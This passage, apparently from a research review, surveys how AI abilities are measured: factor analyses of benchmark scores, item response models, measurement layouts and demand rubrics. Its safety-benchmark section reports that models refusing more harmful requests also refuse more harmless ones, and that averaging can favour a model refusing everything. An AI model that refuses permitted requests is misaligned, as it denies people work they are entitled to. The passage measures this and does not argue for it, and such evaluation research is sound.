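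A general factor can also coexist with narrower ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight language models. The best structure gave each language model a general ability plus a separate, unrelated ability for each of the six benchmarks. On answers not used to fit it, this structure ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single ability. A structure with six unrelated abilities and no general one also reached 95%, but it could not explain why language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

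A benchmark-specific ability may not be a skill in the ordinary sense, because it includes whatever the questions in one benchmark share, such as their format. Hardy and colleagues also found local dependence between questions under every structure they tried, so even the best structure left out some shared causes.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second dimension in the data behind the organisation's index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Benchmarks of computer use and office work had positive weights on it, while some tests of vision and advanced mathematics had negative weights. It was named "Claudiness" because the five systems that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five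 that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Those systems are old now, and the borderline result also depends on how Epoch AI filled in missing scores. It used scores from the five most similar systems, which may have made systems look more alike than they are and so weakened the smaller dimensions. The pattern still fits what outsiders knew of Anthropic's priorities at the time, which favoured coding and other long tasks.

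### Safety benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

The results differ for safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They first estimated each language model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked for factors in the resulting 134 × 8 table. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance between language models, two for 69% and three for 77%.

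The three factors grouped the benchmarks as follows. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and rewards a system for answering them.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | How it scores answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
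| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Recognising harm from context | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

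Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77. Language models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation was only 0.10, whereas Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 for capability benchmarks.

Averaging these scores partly cancels out the differences between systems, because OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. If each benchmark is scaled to variance 1, the variance of their sum is 3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) = 1.9. If all three correlations were positive with the same magnitudes, the variance would be 7.7 and the standard deviation would be twice as large. The average can also reward the wrong behaviour. A system that refuses every request scores 100% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 0% on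 OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. A more discerning system that refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 70% of the harmless ones averages only 63%.

Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard before averaging stops the cancellation, but the average then measures how readily a system refuses, whether or not it should, so a high value is not necessarily good. Anyone choosing a system needs to see how often it refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones, and decide how much each error matters.

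The evidence for more than one safety ability is strong, but the exact number is uncertain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional item response models directly to all the questions and checked how well they described language models left out of the fitting. Adding a second ability improved the results a lot, adding a third improved them less than half as much, and adding a fourth made little difference. Two abilities scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers use three abilities to describe the results but firmly conclude only that there are at least two.

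The names of the factors are even less certain. "Truthfulness" is a doubtful label because Do-Not-Answer, one of the benchmarks that define that factor, tests refusals. The factors also coincide with the scoring methods. Language models score all four benchmarks in the refusal group, while both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group are scored by searching for set phrases. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the scoring rather than the systems' behaviour. Scoring the same answers with several methods would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

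### What single questions measure

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, fits a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from six general reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Ai2 did not specify in the model what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two dimensions dominated each time Ai2 repeated the analysis, and it named them general reasoning and safety.

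Ai2 then calculated how closely each benchmark's score followed the two estimated abilities. In Ai2's figures, the safety scale runs from safe to unsafe. The direction of a fitted scale is arbitrary, so the table below reverses that scale's signs to make higher values mean safer.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
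| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ tests whether a system relies on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson try to book an Uber, and the system must answer from the evidence given instead of assumptions about age. This requires keeping track of who did what, so a low BBQ score may indicate poor reasoning rather than prejudice.

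WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computing, and a system gets a better safety score by failing to provide it. Stronger reasoning therefore lowers a system's WMDP score but raises its BBQ score, so averaging the two as measures of safety would combine opposite effects.

Questions within one benchmark can also differ in what they measure. Most of HarmBench's questions follow the safety dimension, including a request to write a phishing email. Its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", follow safety much less closely. WildJailbreak mixes 2,000 harmful prompts with 250 harmless prompts that check for excessive refusal, and the harmless ones lean towards general reasoning. A single score for each benchmark hides these differences, so there is good reason to group questions by what they appear to measure rather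 than by benchmark.

The correlations don't independently confirm the two dimensions, because Ai2 estimated the abilities from the same questions used to calculate the scores. The surprising correlations are more persuasive than the expected ones, since nothing in the method favoured a link between BBQ and reasoning. But all the language models date from March 2025 or earlier. If current systems rarely lose track of who did what in a BBQ question, reasoning may no longer explain the differences between their scores.

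### How the sample shapes the factors

Factors describe how a particular set of systems differs on a particular set of benchmarks, so changing either set can change the factors. For example, a wide range of release dates can create a general factor almost by itself. Suppose that two skills are uncorrelated among systems released at the same time, with a variance of 1 each, and that the average of each skill rises by one unit a year. Among systems released evenly over five years, the dates add 5²/12 ≈ 2.08 to the variance of each skill and to their covariance, which raises the correlation from zero to 2.08 ÷ 3.08 ≈ 0.68.

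One of Epoch AI's benchmarks has results for systems ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Systems so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in systems' scores on the main factor. When Zhu subtracted the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty was large enough that the true change could be zero or a fall of more than 30 points. Parallel analysis still retained a single factor. Release date therefore probably explains part of the main factor, but not all of it. Zhu warns against treating that part as an illusion, because newer systems really are better. The part explained by release date matters less when choosing between systems released in the same month.

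*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) groups systems by period and suggests that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among systems from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% among those released from September 2024, when systems specialised in reasoning had begun to appear. But the first figure comes from eight systems and the second from four, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. The change might also reflect saturation, because a benchmark's correlations with others fall once most systems score close to 100% on it.

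Near-copies cause a different problem. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models. If one popular base model is strong at mathematics and weak at following instructions, hundreds of models derived from it may repeat the pattern. An analysis that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty in its factors, which may describe that family more than AI systems in general.

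The choice of benchmarks matters just as much, because an ability appears as a factor only if several benchmarks measure it. If ten text benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with one another and one image benchmark correlates at 0.3 with each of them, the second component has a size of 0.88, too small to pass even the looser retention rule. Adding three more image benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 with the first image benchmark and with one another, and at 0.3 with the text benchmarks, raises the second component to 2.74. The systems' visual ability is the same in both cases, but the analysis cannot separate it from noise when only one benchmark tests it.

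Zhu's main analysis could not have found such an ability because it left out the only benchmark with images, which too few systems had a score on. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that answering harmless requests was the reverse of refusal strictness, while Ai2 found that WildJailbreak's harmless prompts aligned more with reasoning. The choice of benchmarks may also explain this difference, because only Ai2 included reasoning benchmarks, and a reasoning dimension is much harder to detect without them. The two studies also used different systems and questions, so other explanations are possible.

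A single ability index cannot reproduce the results once human examinees are included. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern. With only one ability, an examinee with more of it would have a higher expected score on both tests.

Researchers outside Epoch AI therefore extended its index to four abilities in 2026 and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They used a compensatory formula in which every benchmark has a positive or zero weight on each ability. They named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most. The four were fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a system does independently) and legacy question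 answering. The best AI systems ranked above every human group in science. They probably ranked higher than average adults in fluid intelligence, but still below experts.

These four abilities depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further constraints, repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new system in a family tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic scale. The fourth ability may reflect little more than when systems were released, since its most typical benchmarks had no results for systems released after mid-2024. The contrast between puzzles and science is better supported because it is visible in the raw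 scores.

### Why one factor need not mean one mechanism

Psychologists have argued about the meaning of a general factor since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer separates the statistical claim that a single component accounts for much of the variation in test scores from the causal claim that the scores vary together because people differ in a single capacity, such as how fast their brains work. The statistical claim can be true even if the causal claim is false.

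The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can be strongly correlated without a general ability if the tests draw on many of the same small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities, and each test score is the sum of 80 of them chosen at random. Two tests will share about 64 abilities, so their correlation will be about 64 ÷ 80 = 0.8. With 12 such tests, the first component would account for about 82% of the variance, slightly more than in Zhu's data. AI benchmarks could overlap in this way if most of them require systems to read instructions, recall facts and keep track of several steps.

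Other theories also explain the correlations without a single capacity. In mutualism, abilities start out separate but help one another grow, as when better reading leads to a larger vocabulary. The way AI systems are developed could also produce correlations. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers work to improve results on well-known benchmarks. A company with a large budget can collect training data for mathematics, coding and law at the same time, and its next system will then improve at all three, even if progress in one subject doesn't help with the others.

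Epoch AI describes two extreme cases that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one individually because customers want systems that can do everything. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding had not made its systems exceptional at advanced mathematics.

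In the deep world, a system with a high general score should do well even on a task that no developer has prepared for, while in the contingent world it might not. Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained on follow the general factor. But outsiders seldom know what a system was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

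## Can one AI system's abilities be inferred from what each task demands?

Factor studies need results from many systems, and their estimates can change whenever researchers add another system. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the difficulty of each task directly. For example, if robots have to fetch an object, the evaluator can measure the distance to it before any robot tries. If one robot usually succeeds up to 20 metres and usually fails beyond that, its range is about 20 metres, however well other robots do.

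In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed the measurement layout, a Bayesian network that infers one AI system's abilities from its results and the known demands of each task.

### From results to abilities and back

In a measurement layout, the evaluator observes each task's demands and the result. The system's abilities are unobserved. So are its biases, such as a habit of turning right, and a noise level that covers whatever the abilities and biases don't explain. Formulas called linking functions connect all of these. The most common one is

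P = σ(ability − demand)

where σ is the same function as in the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the Rasch model, with a known demand in place of a difficulty that has to be estimated from other examinees' results. The ability has the same unit as the demand, and it equals the demand at which the system succeeds half the time.

For example, suppose a robot's range is at first equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 metres. The robot fetches an object from 2 metres away but fails to fetch one from 4 metres.

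| Range in metres | Prior | Chance of success at 2 metres | Chance of failure at 4 metres | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The evaluator can then use the posterior, which was calculated without any other robot's results, to predict how the robot will perform at distances it has not attempted. The predicted chance of success is 81% at 1 metre and 19% at 5 metres.

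Many tasks make several demands. If a task requires every ability, the layout multiplies the chances of meeting each demand, and if one ability can replace another, it adds them. Burden and colleagues give the example of an agent that must reach a reward hidden behind a wall. This requires navigation, memory and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. If the agent fails but passes other tasks that need only navigation or memory, the most likely explanation is that it lacks object permanence, as in the earlier two-skill network.

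### Contestants in the Animal-AI Olympics

The first test of the method used results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents (programs that act on their own) had to find and reach a reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena. Burden and colleagues analysed 68 agents on 69 of the simpler tasks, without knowing how the agents worked.

Their layout has two abilities. Navigation is the distance an agent can cover, from 0 to 5.3, and vision is how small a reward it can see, from 0 to 1.9. Before an adjustment for noise, the chance of success is

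σ(navigation − distance × (1 + behind/2) + bias × side) × σ(vision − smallness)

The variable "behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent and 1 for a reward behind it, so a reward behind the agent counts as 50% further away. "Side" is −1 for a reward on the left and 1 for one on the right. The formula multiplies the two terms because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward.

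Agents with similar pass rates could have different ability profiles. AirbrainNM passed 54% of the tasks, with estimates of 1.50 for navigation and 1.32 for vision. Daydayup passed 52%, with estimates of 3.48 for navigation and 0.74 for vision. AirbrainNM therefore seems better at vision and Daydayup at navigation. But the standard deviations of their navigation estimates were 0.70 and 1.26 respectively, so chance could explain even the gap in navigation.

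For some agents, the estimated ability stayed close to the prior. The prior treats all navigation abilities from 0 to 5.3 as equally likely, with a mean of 2.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53. After 69 results, the estimate for an agent called Juohmaru was 2.50, with a standard deviation of 1.08. Burden and colleagues present Juohmaru as an agent whose results followed the tasks' demands closely, so the imprecision comes mostly from the small number of tasks.

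Burden and colleagues also hid a fifth of the tasks and predicted their results, repeating this 15 times. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout predicted results better than the agent's average pass rate did.

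It could hardly have done so for the best agents, because the published formula gives even an agent with the highest possible vision only a σ(1.9) = 87% chance of seeing the largest reward. The top contestants passed 99% of the tasks, so their average pass rates were better predictions.

### Simulated agents with hidden profiles

Nobody knew the contestants' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues checked the method on 30 simulated agents. They split into two teams. Team A invented the agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks. Team B designed the layout and used the estimates to describe each agent, without knowing how Team A had built the agents.

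The tasks came from a test of object permanence. In one type, modelled on an experiment with primates and cups, a reward drops out of sight and the agent must choose a ramp that leads to it, and cannot undo a wrong choice. Other tasks have the same ramps and pools of lava but leave the reward in view, so they can reveal reasons for failure other than a lack of object permanence. The layout included seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, movement on flat ground, and coping with lava, ramps and platforms.

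Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness. One of these passed 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of tasks with it, for an average of 53%. Another agent had a 0.5 probability of passing each task, so its average was almost the same. The layout estimated the first agent's ability with lava at 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second agent's noise level at 0.98.

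Team B failed to identify two agents that imitated object permanence by going to the place where they had last seen the reward. This shortcut works on nearly all the tasks, failing only on some of the 36 in which the lights go out while the reward rolls away and changes direction. The layout had no node for the shortcut, so Team B attributed the agents' success to object permanence. Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the few tasks that would expose such an agent, but an evaluator must already suspect the shortcut to know which tasks those are.

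Team A had also built some agents with features that the layout left out, such as trouble with green walls. The table compares the typical error (the root mean squared error) for all the agents with that for the 13 agents whose features were all in the layout. Every ability is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ability | Error for all 30 agents | Error for the 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
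| Movement on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Coping with lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Coping with platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Coping with ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Leaving out a feature roughly doubled the error for object permanence, the ability the test was built to measure. Even with the right features included, the errors for vision and ramps were about a quarter of the scale.

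On tasks held back from the analysis, the layout had a lower Brier score than the agent's average for 21 of the 30 agents, tied for four and did worse for five. Its mean score was 0.127, compared with 0.178 for the averages. These four agents show the range:

| Simulated agent | Brier score of layout | Brier score of average |
|---|---|---|
| Passes half of all tasks at random | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Usually fails when there is lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
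| Finds hidden rewards only in the cup tasks | 0.012 | 0.250 |
| Goes to where it last saw the reward | 0.026 | 0.007 |

A single average is a weak baseline. Two averages, one for tasks with lava and one for tasks without, would also have predicted the second agent's results well.

The third agent shows that a layout can predict well for the wrong reason. This agent had object permanence, but only in the cup tasks. Team B's layout did not include the type of task, so its estimates indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. Its predictions were still almost perfect, because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. They could have been badly wrong on a cup task with a platform.

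### Choosing the demands

Burden and colleagues knew their arena well enough to list its demands, which is harder to do for social behaviour. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied measurement layouts to the Melting Pot contest, which tests whether groups of agents cooperate. The contest's organisers had marked which of 16 demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness, were present in each of 51 scenarios.

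Three of the 16 demands duplicated others exactly. Scores should be lower when a demand is present, but for six more demands they weren't. Tešić and colleagues dropped all nine and kept seven. This was sensible, but it means that what counted as a demand depended partly on the contestants' scores.

Unlike the scores, the profiles showed that the highest-scoring entries did especially well where none of the seven demands was present, and that some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some leading teams gained their advantage in scenarios that hardly rewarded cooperation. For several entries, however, the demands explained so little of the variation in scores that the researchers left those entries out of the profiles.

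### Rubrics for existing benchmarks

Listing demands by hand isn't practical for thousands of benchmark questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) automated the work in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published the following year. They wrote a rubric for each of 18 demands, describing with examples what a task requires at each level from 0 (no demand) to 5+. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks to produce a collection called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

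A question can be demanding in one respect and not in another. In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Eleven of the rubrics cover general abilities such as reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover features that affect success without requiring more ability. One is atypicality, which matters because a system may have memorised a common question. The other is volume, which matters because a system that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although ten additions need no more mathematical ability than one.

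To profile a system, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the level of each demand. As a rough guide to the resulting scores, the forum post *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* explains that a system with a score of 3 on an ability should pass about half the questions that demand level 3 of that ability and no more than level 3 of any other. If a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of them, we can expect the system to fail because its score of 2 on the second ability is below the 4 demanded.

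Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models in this way. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while those that reasoned step by step before answering scored higher on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding. The demand levels also showed that many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, or required other abilities as well.

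The *ADELE technical blog* argues for defining abilities in advance instead of extracting factors from results. This removes the rotation problem described earlier, because the rubrics fix what each axis means, but it doesn't show that the chosen abilities are the ones that make AI systems succeed or fail.

### Is it circular for a language model to rate the demands?

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues combine rubrics with a measurement layout. Language models rate the questions that evaluators then use to test language models, which may seem circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only classifies questions, using rubrics that human experts wrote.

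The reply is partly right. A rater can see that a question involves planning without solving it, and rates the question without using anyone's results. The ratings could therefore turn out to be useless, as those for six of the demands in the Melting Pot contest did. The method would be strictly circular only if the results determined the ratings.

A more serious worry is that the rater and the system under test may share a blind spot. Suppose a trap in a puzzle makes it a level-4 planning task, but the rater overlooks the trap and rates the puzzle level 2. A system that also misses the trap will fail the puzzle and appear unable to plan even at level 2. In the study by Prunty and colleagues, one of the two raters, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the six systems under test. The other rater, GPT-4o, came from the same company as three of the other systems.

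Agreement between raters can't rule this out, since both may miss the same trap. Agreement also varied a lot across the 18 abilities Prunty and colleagues started with. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.81 for theory of mind but only 0.38 for mental simulation, and they dropped two abilities with correlations close to zero. For the other 16, they report that the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. That isn't very reassuring, because the figures for the two dropped abilities were 79% and 82%.

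Comparison with human raters is a better check, and Zhou and colleagues made one for their rubrics. Prunty and colleagues wrote new rubrics and cite evidence that language models agree with people when judging chatbots' answers, which is a different task from applying those rubrics.

The ratings describe what a task demands of a human, and Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a problem even if the ratings agreed perfectly with people's. A human programmer relies on planning, for example, while an AI system may write the same program by recognising a familiar pattern.

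### Profiles of six systems

To help employers decide which tasks to give to AI, Prunty and colleagues collected 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and rated the demands of each. Some demands nearly always occurred together, so the results could not separate the corresponding abilities. For example, questions that required a lot of working memory usually required cognitive flexibility too. The researchers merged such abilities and ended up with eight. With a different collection of questions, they might have merged different abilities.

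They then estimated the eight abilities of six systems from Google and OpenAI, none of which is among the strongest today. Each ability is on the same scale as the rubric's levels, and the table shows four of the eight abilities.

| System | Questions passed | Semantic memory (facts) | Language | Planning and simulation | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 6.25 | 5.03 | 4.25 | 0.27 |
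| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 6.12 | 4.96 | 2.37 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 62% | 6.34 | 2.90 | 1.63 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 6.17 | 2.22 | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 5.73 | 4.93 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 2.95 | 4.07 | 2.31 | 1.58 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that knowledge and language are common strengths, that object permanence is a common weakness, and that the strongest systems stand out in planning and in combining information. The estimates for planning are plausible, but some others are not, such as the estimate that GPT-4o-mini is much better at language than o4-mini, a newer system from the same company. Every question required some language ability, but 97% required level 1 or 2, so the language demands varied little, which made the ability hard to estimate.

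Scores for different abilities need to be compared carefully, because Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 on one rubric is as demanding as level 4 on another. The gap between a score of 6 for semantic memory and 0.3 for object permanence may partly reflect stricter wording in the object permanence rubric. Comparisons between systems on the same ability don't have this problem.

To connect the profiles with work, Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees. Each chose five important activities from their job, such as research or building rapport, and divided 100 points among the abilities that mattered most for each activity. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability estimates, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities, as they did by percentage of correct answers. An employer choosing the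 best of the six systems would therefore have made the same choice without the profiles, though the profiles did change the order of some weaker systems.

The suitability score also doesn't indicate whether a system can do the work. Suppose an activity gets 70 points for language and 30 for planning. GPT-4o-mini scores 0.7 × 4.93 + 0.3 × 0.03 ≈ 3.5, which is respectable by the study's standards, yet its planning estimate suggests it would struggle with even the simplest planning. The points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the activity requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to choose what to try out, not to replace a trial.

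### Between the average and the weakest ability

Most of the questions made demands on several abilities, so Prunty and colleagues needed a rule for combining them. For each ability that a question requires, the margin m is the system's ability minus the demand. With K required abilities, the soft-minimum rule is

z = α − (1/τ) × log((1/K) × Σ exp(−τm)) and P = σ(z)

where the sum covers the required abilities and α is an intercept that raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. The parameter τ sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. As τ approaches 0, z approaches α plus the average margin, which is a compensatory rule. As τ grows, the smallest margin dominates, and the weakest ability decides the result.

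Here are the chances of success with α = 0 for a system that exceeds one demand by 3 levels (7 in the last column) and falls short of another by 1.

| Rule | Margins 3 and −1 | Margins 7 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (τ = 0) | 73% | 95% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 42% | 42% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | 34% | 34% |
| Weakest ability only | 27% | 27% |

Under this rule, adding a demand can raise the predicted chance of success, although an extra requirement should never make a task easier. If a question requires only the weak ability, the chance is σ(−1) = 27% for any τ. When τ = 1, adding a second demand that the system easily meets raises it to 42%, because the formula averages over the required abilities before taking the logarithm. Multiplying separate chances, as Burden and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

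Prunty and colleagues chose τ by simulation. They generated results for 20 simulated systems with known abilities, estimated the abilities from those results, and calculated the correlation between the true and estimated values. With τ = 0, the correlation was only 0.61 for information integration and control, because every question required this ability and the data rarely isolated its contribution. With τ = 1, it rose to 0.83. The correlation for instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76, making it the lowest among the eight abilities. They still used τ = 1 for the real systems because no other setting had a higher minimum correlation.

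The simulation shows which rule would make abilities easiest to estimate if that rule were true, which is a weak reason to believe that real tasks follow it. Prunty and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether strong factual knowledge can make up for poor planning in AI systems.

### Can a single system be profiled alone?

Burden and colleagues present it as a main advantage of their method that it doesn't depend on results from other systems. With the soft-minimum rule, however, one system's results can't determine its overall level, because the origin of the ability scale is arbitrary, as in other item response models. A system with abilities of 4 and 2 and an intercept of −1 has the same chance of success on every question as one with abilities of 3 and 1 and an intercept of 0, so the results can establish only that the first ability is two levels above the second.

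The simulations confirm this. Prunty and colleagues separated the shape of a profile, meaning how far each ability lies above or below the system's own mean, from its level, which is that mean. They compared three ways of handling the intercept:

| Intercept | Correlation with true shape | Correlation with true level |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate for each system | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| One estimate shared by all systems | 0.92 | 0.98 |
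| Fixed at its true value | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving all the systems the same intercept solves the problem, because any difference in their overall success must then come from their abilities. But it also makes each level relative to the group, a dependence the method was supposed to avoid. Prunty and colleagues warn that adding or removing a system may shift all the levels.

All systems had the same intercept in the simulation, but real systems may not. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed fewer questions than GPT-4o-mini, an older and generally weaker system. This might be because Gemini often gave answers in a format the scoring program rejected. Such a problem would affect every kind of question, so it would belong in the intercept. If all systems share one intercept, the statistical model can only attribute these failures to a lack of ability.

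An evaluator can still get an ability level from one system alone by fixing the intercept in advance. The Animal-AI layout does this by leaving the intercept out, which defines an agent's navigation ability as the distance at which it has an even chance of meeting that demand. ADeLe's scores are defined similarly and, as *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out, they don't change when evaluators test more systems, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index. With such a convention, however, any general source of failure that isn't modelled separately still lowers the ability estimates.

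### Estimates above the hardest task

None of the questions that Prunty and colleagues used reached level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities, and only 7% reached level 4 for semantic memory. Five of the six systems had semantic memory estimates between 5.7 and 6.4, but no question tested whether they could meet demands that high.

The figures come from extending the curve beyond the data. Suppose a system passes 90% of the level-4 questions on one ability, and the test has no harder questions. If each extra level lowers z by 1, as Prunty and colleagues assume, the system's ability is 4 + 2.2 = 6.2, since σ(2.2) = 0.90. If each level instead lowers z by 2, its ability is only 5.1. Both versions fit the result at level 4 but predict different success rates on harder questions. A success rate of 95% instead of 90% would raise the first estimate to 6.9, so small differences in success rate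 near the top of the test produce large differences in estimated ability.

A very high estimate can also mean that the ratings are irrelevant, and the results alone can't distinguish this from great knowledge. If the systems failed no more often on questions rated high for factual knowledge than on others, the model would raise its estimate of their semantic memory until that demand had no effect. The same would happen if the rater had marked obscure-looking questions as demanding when they weren't.

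ADeLe has the same limit at the top of its scale. Its highest category, 5+, covers every demand beyond the rubric's last example, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), and some published scores go beyond the hardest level in the data. Zhou and colleagues say that their scales do not saturate, because the levels describe tasks and can always be extended upwards. That is true of the scales, but a particular set of questions may still have none hard enough to measure higher abilities. Burden and colleagues were more cautious in the Animal-AI study and capped each ability at the greatest demand in the tasks. An estimate near 5.3 there is best read as "at least about 5.3".

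### What recovery from simulated data can show

The correlations of 0.92 and 0.98 come from favourable conditions. As in Kang's simulations of missing results, the fitted model matched the one that had produced the data. Prunty and colleagues drew the imaginary systems' abilities from the same prior they later used to estimate them, and they generated the results with the same soft-minimum rule and the same τ. Every demand rating was also exactly right, and no system used a shortcut.

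This kind of test can reveal that a method would fail even if its assumptions were true. Here it exposed one such failure, because separate intercepts left the overall level almost unknown. It also showed that 19,535 questions are enough to separate eight abilities if the assumptions hold. It can't show that they hold for Gemini or GPT, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge.

The two-team study by Burden and colleagues was a harder test because Team A did not have to follow Team B's layout. Its agents could be confused by coloured walls, succeed in only one type of task or imitate an ability they lacked, and the layout described these agents worst. Prunty and colleagues could make their test harder in a similar way, by generating results with one value of τ and analysing them with another, or by adding errors to the ratings. With real systems, they could raise one demand of a question while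 keeping the others fixed, and check whether success falls by as much as the profile predicts.

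## How can pass marks, graded scores and agent runs enter one model?

Most of the formulas so far use pass/fail results. AI evaluators also have rubric grades, similarity scores between 0 and 1, votes on which of two answers is better, and logs of agents that worked on a single task for hours. All of these can help estimate the same abilities if each kind of result has its own response model, a formula for the probability of that result at each ability level.

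| Kind of result | Example | Response model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | A marked exam question | P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)) |
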